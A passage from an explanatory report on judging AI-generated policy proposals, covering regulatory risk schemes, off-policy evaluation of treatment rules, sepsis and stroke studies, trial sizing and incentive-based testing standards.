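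The dispatch rule needs a randomized trial before the service adopts it everywhere, because any harm it caused would be severe and hard to tell from ordinary deaths. A scoring system that added up points for each answer might not require a trial, because the rule would score well for being easy to reverse.

The welfare rule is riskier than it looks. The agency can restart a payment within days, but a family that misses rent may lose its home first, and people who don't know how to appeal will never appear in the figures. The agency should first let the system list the people it would cut off, without acting on the list, while caseworkers investigate a sample. It could also change the proposal, which is often less work than testing it. If a mismatch led to a letter asking for an explanation while payments continued, the worst result would be much milder, and the agency could reasonably start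 with less evidence.

### Schemes that grade AI uses by their stakes

Regulators already vary their demands according to what could go wrong. But most of their schemes apply to the AI tool rather than to its individual proposals, so a harmful proposal can be adopted without anyone having tested its effects.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, a seven-step process for drug companies that use an AI model to produce evidence for the agency. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role and rates the risk. It then plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

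The risk rating combines two factors. "Model influence" is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how much harm a wrong answer could do. In one of FDA's invented examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model analyzes images of vials to check that they contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could lead to a wrong dose, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium. FDA expects stricter performance criteria, and more detail about them, as the risk rises. A company whose model falls short can improve it, add safeguards or reduce its influence by bringing in other evidence.

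The idea of influence applies well to other institutions. If the ambulance service relied on an AI system's own simulation to show that the new rule saved lives, it would need to examine that simulation closely, but how the system had arrived at the rule would hardly matter if the service ran a trial instead.

But FDA's framework is for testing a tool in a particular role, and it does not cover AI that discovers drugs or only helps to write an application. This leaves no gap for medicines, because a drug designed by an AI system still has to pass clinical trials. A council has no equivalent of the 1962 law requiring such trials. If it copied only the framework, an ordinance generated by a chatbot would need no testing when no AI-generated evidence was used to support it.

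The framework is not binding, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* was still calling it a draft in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had left, along with Makary. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work. (Anyone looking for a final version may need a different search term, since FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.)

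A 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists the main duties as testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and public accountability. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied. They can grant waivers, but must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

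These rules also require testing of the tool, and an agency can avoid them by arguing that the AI only assists. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An official who approves a chatbot's draft in minutes could say that their own judgment was the principal basis for the decision.

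Officials can also use waivers to avoid the rules. Homeland Security's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even for prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that experts are alarmed. Some waivers are justified, because delay can do more harm than an untested system. But if one official can waive every requirement, the department's safeguards depend on that person's restraint.

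The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including judging eligibility for public benefits, assisting judges and dispatching ambulances. Developers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. Many public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. That assessment comes closer to examining the proposal, but a public body doesn't have to show that the new system would do better than the practice it replaces.

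Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, software that uses a dispatch rule to choose the ambulance will count as high-risk under the Act, but a general chatbot that drafts the same rule for dispatchers to apply by hand probably won't, although a bad rule would cause the same deaths either way.

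The CRAFT principles fit Kingsland's situation better because they are meant for officials who use language models to make policy. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) propose five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials should remain able to do the work without the model, check its output against original sources and expert knowledge, and make a named person answerable for each decision. They should also look for groups that the model under-represents, and disclose its use. Only the disclosure requirement has an explicit scale, under which officials must disclose more when a model contributes substance than when it corrects grammar.

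The five principles come from academics at Stellenbosch University in South Africa and are not binding. If Kingsland had followed them, the council would have known who wrote its ordinance, and someone would probably have noticed the missing zoning district. But an ordinance could satisfy all five without reducing the noise for residents.

### When a light check is enough

Testing takes staff time that an institution could spend on other proposals. Kingsland's manager had 1,974 ChatGPT sessions in just under three years, or about 56 a month. If one in ten produced a proposal, a two-day review of each would take about half of one employee's time. The five questions should take an hour at most, and most proposals should get no more than a light check.

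A test is worth its cost only if it could prevent a larger loss. Suppose inspecting valves in a bad order would add $20,000 a year to the utility's repair bill, and a proper trial of the new order would cost $50,000. Even if the new order were certain to be worse, using it for a year would cost less than the trial. The utility should adopt it, keep the cap on inspection intervals and check the repair bills after a year.

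A light check can also be enough for a high-stakes proposal if earlier work has already resolved the main uncertainty. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that regulators should name the uncertainty each piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. Laboratory comparison can settle so much about a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, that another trial in patients may add little, but only a trial can resolve the uncertainty about an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tried in humans.

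An ambulance service considering a dispatch rule that had passed a trial in a neighboring city would need to check whether its own roads, crews and hospitals were different enough to change the result. That might take a few weeks of work with its records. A rule that no service had used would need a full trial.

People who want a proposal adopted tend to describe it as small, reversible or a near copy of something else. The institution can discourage this by having someone else answer the five questions, and by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen proposals that qualified for a light check. If several of those turned out to be harmful, the institution would know it was assigning light checks too readily.

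## Judging the evidence from past data, simulation, silent running and trials

Most institutions have years of records, and analyzing them costs little and puts nobody at risk. Much of the evidence for rules devised by AI systems therefore comes from past data, and the best-documented cases are in medicine. Many of these rules come from reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a score for the results to learn to make a series of decisions, such as hourly drug doses.

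*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for such rules on a six-rung ladder. The table applies the six rungs to the ambulance service's dispatch rule.

| Rung | Question | What the ambulance service could do |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem given to the program match the real one? | Score the rule on deaths as well as response times |
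| Identification | Can the records support a comparison? | Check how often dispatchers already did what the rule recommends |
| Estimation | Would the rule have done better? | Estimate deaths under the rule from past calls |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Repeat the estimate for winter, rural calls and a smaller fleet |
| Prospective study | Does the rule help in actual use? | Run it silently, then in a randomized trial |
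| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Keep measuring deaths after adoption |

Each stage of testing depends on the earlier ones. If the program's score is badly chosen, even a perfect trial measures the wrong thing. Zhao warns that scoring a program on length of stay can reward sending patients home too early, and that a record may show what a doctor ordered but not what the patient received.

Zhao finds that most research on these rules stops at estimates from past data. These estimates can identify promising rules and eliminate poor ones before any patient is exposed, but it is misleading to describe a high estimate as an improvement in care. Zhao therefore wants every study to carry an "evidence card" listing the highest level of evidence it reached.

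### Estimating a rule's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new rule would have done from records made under the old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new rule recommends. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, give the weight for each patient as

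*w* = ∏ π(*a* | *s*) / μ(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the patient's recorded condition at the time of a decision, and *a* is what the doctor did. The doctors' probability of taking that action for such a patient is μ, and the new rule's probability is π. The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the ratios for all the patient's decisions.

Suppose a new rule would give every patient a drug early, and a hospital has records of eight patients, with one decision each. Doctors gave the drug early to one in four moderately ill patients and to half of the severely ill. Under the new rule, π is 1 for early treatment and 0 for late treatment.

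| Patient | Recorded condition | Doctors' chance of treating early | What the doctor did | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate | 1/4 | Early | Survived | 4 |
| 2 | Moderate | 1/4 | Late | Survived | 0 |
| 3 | Moderate | 1/4 | Late | Survived | 0 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1/4 | Late | Died | 0 |
| 5 | Severe | 1/2 | Early | Survived | 2 |
| 6 | Severe | 1/2 | Early | Died | 2 |
| 7 | Severe | 1/2 | Late | Died | 0 |
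| 8 | Severe | 1/2 | Late | Died | 0 |

Four of the eight patients (50%) survived. The survivors who received early treatment have a combined weight of 6 out of 8, so the estimated survival under the new rule is 75%. Patient 1 counts four times because that patient represents all four moderately ill patients and was the only one of them to receive early treatment.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on patient 1. If that patient had died, the estimate would have fallen from 75% to 25%. Statisticians measure this fragility with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 64/24, or about 2.7, so the eight records provide less information than three equally weighted ones would.

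### When doctors rarely did what the rule recommends

The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose a rule makes a recommendation every hour for a day, and doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with it each time. Only about 8% of patients will have a full day of care that matches the rule. If the chance is 70%, about one patient in 5,200 will. Everyone else has a weight of zero, and the few who match have very large weights. If doctors never took a recommended action for some kind of patient, the records contain no evidence about how that action affects those patients.

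Past data are therefore most reliable for judging rules that stay close to current practice. Matsson and colleagues accept this limit and build rules from the treatments doctors already choose most often for each kind of patient. In tests on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, these rules had higher estimated values on average than current practice, while the estimates for rules from reinforcement learning varied too widely to be of much use. But this method can't find treatments that doctors rarely try, and finding them is often the reason for consulting an AI system.

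Other methods replace the weights with a statistical model that predicts how each patient would have done. They give steadier estimates, but where doctors rarely took the recommended action, the model extrapolates from patients who were treated differently, and the estimate looks precise even though little evidence supports it.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

Importance sampling also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's result. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see at the bedside that 50 of them are sicker. Of those 50, 60% will die, compared with 20% of the others, and the drug makes no difference to anyone. The doctors give it early to 40 of the less sick patients but to only 10 of the sicker ones, because they think the other sicker patients are beyond help.

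Of the 50 patients treated early, 14 die (28%), compared with 26 of the 50 treated late (52%). Importance sampling would predict that treating everyone early would cut the death rate from 40% to 28%, but the rate would stay at 40%. A million records would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error.

A good drug can look harmful if doctors save it for their sickest patients. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025), patients who received a second blood-pressure drug when they already needed high doses of the first were more likely to die. Rimawi attributes this to how ill they were by then, not to the timing of the second drug.

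### An apparent gain in a stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a South Korean study, is an unusually thorough attempt to find out whether an estimated gain was real. It used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 large hospitals, and its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Programs learned to choose among six strategies for preventing further clots, such as one or two antiplatelet drugs, or an anticoagulant with a statin. Rhee wanted to test the evaluation methods and did not propose the resulting rule for use.

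Importance sampling was unusable because the effective sample size was equivalent to only about 94 of the 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. Doctors had given 59% of patients the most common strategy and 2% the rarest. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the results of following a given rule. Many studies take a shortcut and use the learning program's own prediction of its success, but here that gave estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large.

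The score was based on disability three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The AI rule beat the doctors on this score by 0.0069, with a p-value of 0.048, which is below the conventional 5% threshold. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the gain rose to 0.0101 and the p-value fell to 0.0002.

Rhee suspected that the score partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To check, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts that did not include treatment. The model explained about 70% of the variation. Rhee then scored each patient on the difference between their actual and predicted disability.

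| What the score counted | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus the prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, with early worsening also adjusted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus the prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

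Both rules start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based on facts known at arrival should not, in principle, change which rule is best or by how much. The large drop, from 0.0069 to 0.0033, suggests that part of the AI rule's apparent benefit came from differences between patients. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the drop alone is weak evidence. But Rhee also adjusted the two parts of the score separately. Adjusting only the three-month result turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065, which shows that this part of the score was the main source of the apparent benefit.

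The usual safeguards would have missed the distortion, which came from severity that the registry recorded and that had entered through the score. Rhee tried 14 versions of the score, and correcting for that many attempts would have disqualified the p-value of 0.048 but not the one of 0.0002. The stronger result also had a high E-value, about 18. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the result to explain the finding away, so a high one doesn't rule out distortion from a recorded factor.

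Two further checks without reinforcement learning also found little or no benefit. A simpler model of treatment effects lost 75% to 90% of its signal after the same adjustment, and a direct analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes with any of the treatments compared. Two other standard techniques were uninformative because the data violated their assumptions.

The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Adding that back gives a gain of about 0.0045, less than 3% of the smallest difference Rhee considers important to patients. Even the original 0.0069 was only about 4%. The hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve, so the study doesn't rule out AI rules beating doctors elsewhere.

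### AI rules for sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the most studied condition in this research. In septic shock, the severe form, blood pressure falls so low that organs receive too little blood. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they disagree about how much to give and when.

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from intensive-care records what doses of fluids and vasopressors to recommend. Using a form of importance sampling, they estimated that more patients would survive under its recommendations. The following year, Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines that warned of the main dangers in such work, including unrecorded reasons for treatment and unsuitable evaluation methods. Komorowski and two of his four co-authors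 helped write these guidelines.

Rhee criticises the AI Clinician's evaluation for using importance sampling without confirming the result by a second method, and for not checking whether the score reflected patients' initial condition. Rhee makes similar criticisms of *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2024), which reported estimated survival up to 10% higher. The paper's program used vasopressors quite differently from doctors, so the records were least informative about the advice that departed furthest from practice. Matsson and colleagues describe an earlier program that recommended lower vasopressor doses than doctors gave to severely ill patients. Its reasoning was hidden in a neural network, so nobody could easily tell whether it had found a better treatment or made a mistake.

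Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues published the most careful of the sepsis studies, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, in JAMA in March 2025. They asked the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug. Their program used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule, and they then tested the rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

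Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have been started on vasopressin, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. The rule typically called for it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, compared with the doctors' 0.37. When care matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% range 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers also tested for two links that should not exist, including one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered hour, and found neither.

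Still, the gap between 87% and 31% means the rule recommended the drug for more than half the patients without their doctors ever giving it. Even when the doctors gave vasopressin and the rule recommended it, the starting hour matched for only 14% of patients. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers divided the records into two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave each part of the score equal weight. Zhao argues that when small changes to the score lead to very different rules, a study has found a problem with its score rather than a winning rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues' result is fragile, but not quite that bad, since what changed was the evidence of benefit.

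The E-value was only 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it was linked to both following the rule and surviving, each by a risk ratio of about 1.46. Possible factors include where the infection was and how soon doctors dealt with its source, neither of which was in the data. Another is a family's decision against further treatment, which would make both a second drug and survival less likely.

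The benefit is also larger than earlier trials suggest. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, cites randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the risk of death was about 5% lower, with a range that included no effect. Those trials mostly compared drugs rather than starting times, so a well-timed dose could do better. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledged that confounding might explain their result and called for randomized trials before bedside use.

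Some readers were quicker to draw conclusions for practice. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presented the study as a sign that doctors could save lives by starting the drug earlier and more often. However, a specialist quoted in the article said the program had not been shown to make better decisions than clinicians. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cited the study as one reason doctors could start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines suggest.

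Other records suggest the opposite. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25. Among the 57 patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, an irregular heartbeat was more common when the doctors had started vasopressin too early (47%) than when they had withheld it too long (13%). De Nadal warns that this subgroup was small and that confounding could explain the results. More retrospective studies like this would be unlikely to settle the disagreement.

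Researchers are still producing treatment rules judged on past records. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade patients' progress from their discharge summaries, then trained a treatment rule on the grades. This may improve the score, the lowest rung of Zhao's ladder, but the researchers again tested the rule that way.

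### Simulation and silent running

A simulation lets an institution try a rule on invented or replayed cases without harming anyone. In 2010 Matthew Maxwell and colleagues simulated the ambulance services of two metropolitan areas to develop rules for repositioning idle ambulances. In the simulations, ambulances following these rules reached more calls within a time limit than ambulances assigned to fixed stations. The ambulance service could test dispatch rules in a simulation of last year's calls and discard any that performed badly.

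A good result would be weaker evidence, because a simulation includes only what its builders put in. They may not know that a bridge floods or that tired crews drive more slowly. They would also need a formula that estimates deaths from response times, and for many kinds of call nobody has a reliable one. Zhao makes a similar criticism of hospital simulations, which may leave out how staff respond to a new system.

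Silent running uses live cases. The dispatch software would recommend an ambulance for each call, and the service would record the recommendation but follow the old rule. Within weeks the service would know whether the software crashed, how often it chose a vehicle that was out of service, and how often it disagreed with the dispatchers. Experienced dispatchers could then review a sample of the disagreements.

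But silent running can't measure the rule's effect on deaths, because nobody acts on the rule's recommendations. It also becomes less realistic each time the software and the dispatcher disagree. If the software would have sent ambulance 7 but the dispatcher sent ambulance 12, ambulance 7 remains available for the next call, even though it would have been busy under the new rule.

Imperial College London registered a study that comes close to silent running, using an AI clinician tool for sepsis. According to FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, the tool analyzes live patient records and recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, and the researchers will use what they learn to refine it. The study is observational, so the researchers don't assign anyone's treatment. With only 15 participants planned at two sites, the study could show whether the tool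 works on a ward but not whether it saves lives.

### What a randomized trial adds

Randomization prevents a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient from influencing who gets the new treatment. A trial also tests the rule as people use it, including when they ignore it.

No trial that assigned patients to the AI Clinician or to the 2025 vasopressin rule appears to have reported results by early December 2026. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* that most studies of such systems focus on developing models rather than testing them prospectively. The vasopressin researchers plan to introduce their model in clinical settings and then expand its use nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

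However, a large trial has tested the general idea that earlier vasopressin is better. In VASSPR, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho compared starting the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with waiting until 0.4. The trial began in February 2024, before the AI study appeared. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports the results, which JAMA published in October. Among 3,959 adults, starting early did not improve survival, shorten hospital stays or speed recovery. Heart-related shock was slightly more common in the early group.

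This is strong evidence against starting vasopressin early for everyone, but weaker evidence against the AI rule. The rule's typical starting dose of 0.20 lies between the two that VASSPR tested, and the rule accounted for each patient's condition. HospiMedica reports that patients did worse when doctors started the drug earlier than the rule advised, so the rule's defenders could say that 0.1 was too early.

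The trial's size weakens this defense. If 33% of patients die with late treatment, as the trial's planners assumed, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower the figure to about 28.5%. With 3,959 patients, VASSPR should have had a good chance of detecting a difference that large. The comparison is rough, because the AI study measured agreement with the rule hour by hour. But the rule recommended vasopressin for nearly nine patients in ten, so much of its supposed benefit would have to come from using the drug earlier and more widely. A hospital should now want a trial of the rule itself before adopting it.

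Kalimouttou and colleagues fairly defend the use of past data by noting that a trial with three or four groups can't cover every possible way of using a drug. Researchers can search the records for a promising rule and then test that one. A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic shows how hospitals might run such a test cheaply. Its pilot uses software built into the electronic record system to assign about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*.

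### How large the ambulance trial must be

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of calls in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The death rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% test, while *z*₂ depends on power and is 1.28 for 90%. To detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%, the service needs

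*n* = 10.5 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 98,000

That is 196,000 calls in total, about a year's worth. Accepting 80% power would shorten the trial to about nine months. If the rule saved half as many lives, detecting the benefit would take about four years, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of calls needed. The harmful version of the rule would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of passing a year-long trial.

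The service may not need that much protection. By the earlier calculation, it needed evidence favoring the new rule by only 2 to 1 if a bad rule would stay in force for a year. Suppose it ran the trial for three months and adopted the new rule if fewer patients died under it. The good version would pass 95% of the time and the harmful version 21% of the time, so a pass would favor the good version by about 4.4 to 1. If a bad rule would stay in force for five years, the service would need 10 to 1, which would take about eight months to reach by the same method.

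These figures assume that the service can assign each call separately. It probably can't, because callers under both rules would share one fleet.

### Randomizing by site

The service could instead assign whole districts by lot for a week at a time, in what statisticians call a cluster-randomized trial. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the VASSPR trial did this with hospitals. A lottery decided whether each hospital began with the low or the high starting dose, and the hospital then switched every month. Each hospital therefore served as its own comparison, and both groups included winter patients. Patients stayed in the group they were first assigned to, even if the hospital switched the next day.

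The researchers built the assigned dose into the standard electronic order, so nurses knew when to start the drug. Doctors could overrule the assigned dose for any patient. The hospitals included every eligible adult and collected most results automatically. Everyone knew which dose was in use, which could have affected other care but could hardly have affected the recording of deaths.

The disadvantage is that patients in the same place and period tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. A simple cluster trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients, where *m* is the number in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are. Peltan and colleagues assumed a ρ of 0.003. Suppose the ambulance service has 20 districts, each with about 192 calls a week. With that ρ, the trial would need 57% more calls and take about a year and a half.

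If ambulances often cross district lines, the whole city would have to switch between rules from week to week. Each cluster would contain about 3,850 calls, and the same formula gives a trial of 12 years. That is probably far too long, since alternating between the rules cancels some of the similarity within clusters, and ρ may be smaller for ambulance calls than for septic shock. The service can estimate ρ from old records before the trial begins. Even so, a trial with many small clusters is usually much more informative than one with a few large clusters and the same total number of calls.

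If a new rule will eventually reach every site, the order in which sites receive it can also be random, which makes the rollout a trial.

### Policies that happen only once

A council that passes one zoning ordinance for one town has nothing to randomize, but it can compare the town with similar towns that kept their old rules. Suppose daily water use rises from 100 gallons per person to 104 in the town with the ordinance, and from 100 to 110 in the others. The estimated effect is a saving of 6 gallons per person per day. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that water use would have changed by the same amount in all the towns without the ordinance. The council can look for signs that this assumption is wrong by checking whether water use followed similar trends in earlier years. Rhee abandoned the method in the stroke study because the groups failed that check.

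If no single town is a good match, analysts can combine several, weighting them so that the mixture closely follows the town's past water use. They can then repeat the analysis for each comparison town as if it had passed the ordinance. If there are 19 comparison towns and the town that passed the ordinance shows the largest saving, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 20. With only four comparison towns, that chance can't be lower than one in five.

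Both methods need data from before the change, which the council can't collect later. Before the vote, it should decide what to measure and write down what it expects to happen and by when. If the ordinance is meant to keep noise near homes below a certain level, for example, residents can later check whether it did.

The council can also test parts of a policy separately. For Kingsland's data-center ordinance, an engineer could measure the noise 300 and 500 feet from an existing data center. A water utility elsewhere could supply water-use figures for centers with and without closed-loop cooling. Neither would show how many developers the ordinance would drive away, and centers that chose closed-loop cooling may differ in other ways. But the noise measurements would take a few days, and the council could learn from them whether its 500-foot rule was likely to protect anyone from the noise.

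## Allowing for a proposer that is prolific, persuasive or has a good record

An institution can run sound trials and still adopt mostly useless proposals if few of the proposals it tests are any good. Suppose it tests 1,000 proposals, each in a trial with a 2.5% significance level and 80% power, and that each proposal either improves on established practice or makes no difference.

| Share of proposals that are better | Trials required | Better proposals that pass | Useless proposals that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
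|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One | 160 | 20 | 11% |
| 5% | One | 40 | 24 | 37% |
| 1% | One | 8 | 25 | 76% |
| 1% | Two | 6.4 | 0.6 | 9% |

When a proposal passes a trial, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 32, which is the power divided by the significance level. If 1% of proposals are better, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 32 to 99, so only about one in four of those that pass is better. A second pass multiplies the odds by 32 again and raises the probability to 91%. The second round adds few trials in this case, because only the 33 proposals that passed the first round need it. It wrongly rejects one or two of the eight better proposals among them.

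The number of proposals doesn't by itself affect these percentages. If 5% of proposals are better than established practice, an institution that tests 20 can expect the same useless share as one that tests 1,000. But a system that writes ten times as many proposals probably doesn't have ten times as many good ideas, so the institution needs to know its hit rate, the share of its proposals that are better. To keep the useless share below 10%, the hit rate needs to be about 22% if the institution requires one trial, and just under 1% if it requires two.

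The institution can estimate the hit rate from how many proposals pass. Out of 1,000, about 25 would pass if none were better, 33 if 1% were, and 64 if 5% were. With only 100 trials, the last two figures would be about three and six, and either hit rate could easily produce either number by chance. Few institutions will ever run even 100 trials, so hospitals or cities that use the same AI system would have to pool their results, including the failures.

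Harmful proposals rarely pass a large trial, so most useless proposals that pass one waste money and effort but don't kill anyone. Small trials are worse at screening out harmful proposals. The good version of the dispatch rule was only about 4.4 times as likely as the harmful one to pass the three-month ambulance trial. If 20% of a system's dispatch rules are better than the old rule and the rest are harmful, a pass raises the probability that a rule is better to 52%, well above the adoption threshold of one third. If only 1% are better, a pass raises it to about 4%, and the service should keep the old rule or run a longer trial.

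An ambulance service could not run 1,000 trials, so it would have to screen the proposals first. Suppose a review by dispatchers and an analysis of old calls let through 80% of the good rules and 10% of the useless ones. If ten of the 1,000 rules were good, 107 would remain, including eight good ones. If the service then ran one trial of each, about six good rules and two or three useless ones would pass. It would find as many good rules as it would by running two trials of every rule, with about a tenth of the trials.

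When tests cost little, a system can run many of them and report the best. If it tries ten useless versions of a rule on the same records, the chance that at least one passes at the 2.5% level is 22%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of versions. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that this correction is appropriate to the extent that the cost of research stays the same however many hypotheses the researcher tests. When the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, they find that no correction is needed. An AI system adds almost nothing to the cost of research by trying another version on old records, so the full correction should apply. To apply it, the institution has to know how many versions the system tried.

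### What a costly trial reveals about the proposer

Having to pay for a trial can deter a company from testing a useless drug if the test is strict enough. Let *C* be the cost of a trial, *R* the company's financial reward if the drug is approved (not the loss from a false rejection), and α the significance level. A company that tests a drug it knows to be useless can expect a profit of α*R* − *C*, which is negative whenever α is less than *C*/*R*. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator that commits to a significance level of *C*/*R* can screen out every proposer whose innovation looks undesirable given what the proposer knows. For an average late-stage drug trial, this level is about 15%, much looser than the usual 2.5%. Tetenov also had government programs in mind.

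Keeping out proposers who expect to fail doesn't guarantee that most approved drugs work. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the share of approved drugs that could be useless. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. Companies that run 1,000 trials spend $50 billion, so they need at least 50 approvals to break even. At a significance level of 1.25%, no more than about 12.5 useless drugs would pass, even if all 1,000 were useless. If the companies at least break even, useless drugs make up at most a quarter of the approvals.

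In general, the share of approvals that are useless is at most α*R*/*C*, so setting α to *C*/(4*R*) keeps it to 25% or less. The regulator needs to know the cost and the reward, and that companies aren't losing money overall, which is easy to observe, but it doesn't need a prior of its own. The 25% limit is a judgment. Bates and colleagues argue that rejecting an effective drug generally harms society more than approving an ineffective one, so a regulator should tolerate a moderate share of useless approvals.

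If the significance level is even slightly too loose, most approvals can be useless. In one of their examples, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One proposer in a hundred has an idea with an 80% chance of working, and the others know that theirs are useless. If the significance level is just below 1%, only the promising proposers run trials, and about 3% of approvals are useless. If it is just above 1%, everyone runs a trial, and about 93% of approvals are useless. Drug companies do have plenty of poor ideas they could test. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches a late-stage trial.

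The table shows the highest possible useless share if a drug's late-stage trials cost $50 million. The middle two columns come from Bates and colleagues, and the last applies their formula to a single trial at the usual level.

| Value of approval | Two trials (0.0625%) | One strict trial (0.5%) | One ordinary trial (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | 10% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 12.5% | No limit | No limit |
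| $100 billion | No limit | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that a company could at least break even by testing drugs it knows are useless. Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial standard is too strict for typical drugs and too loose for the most profitable ones. The last column is a reason to worry about the FDA's one-trial policy, although the confirmatory evidence the agency also requires should reduce the risk.

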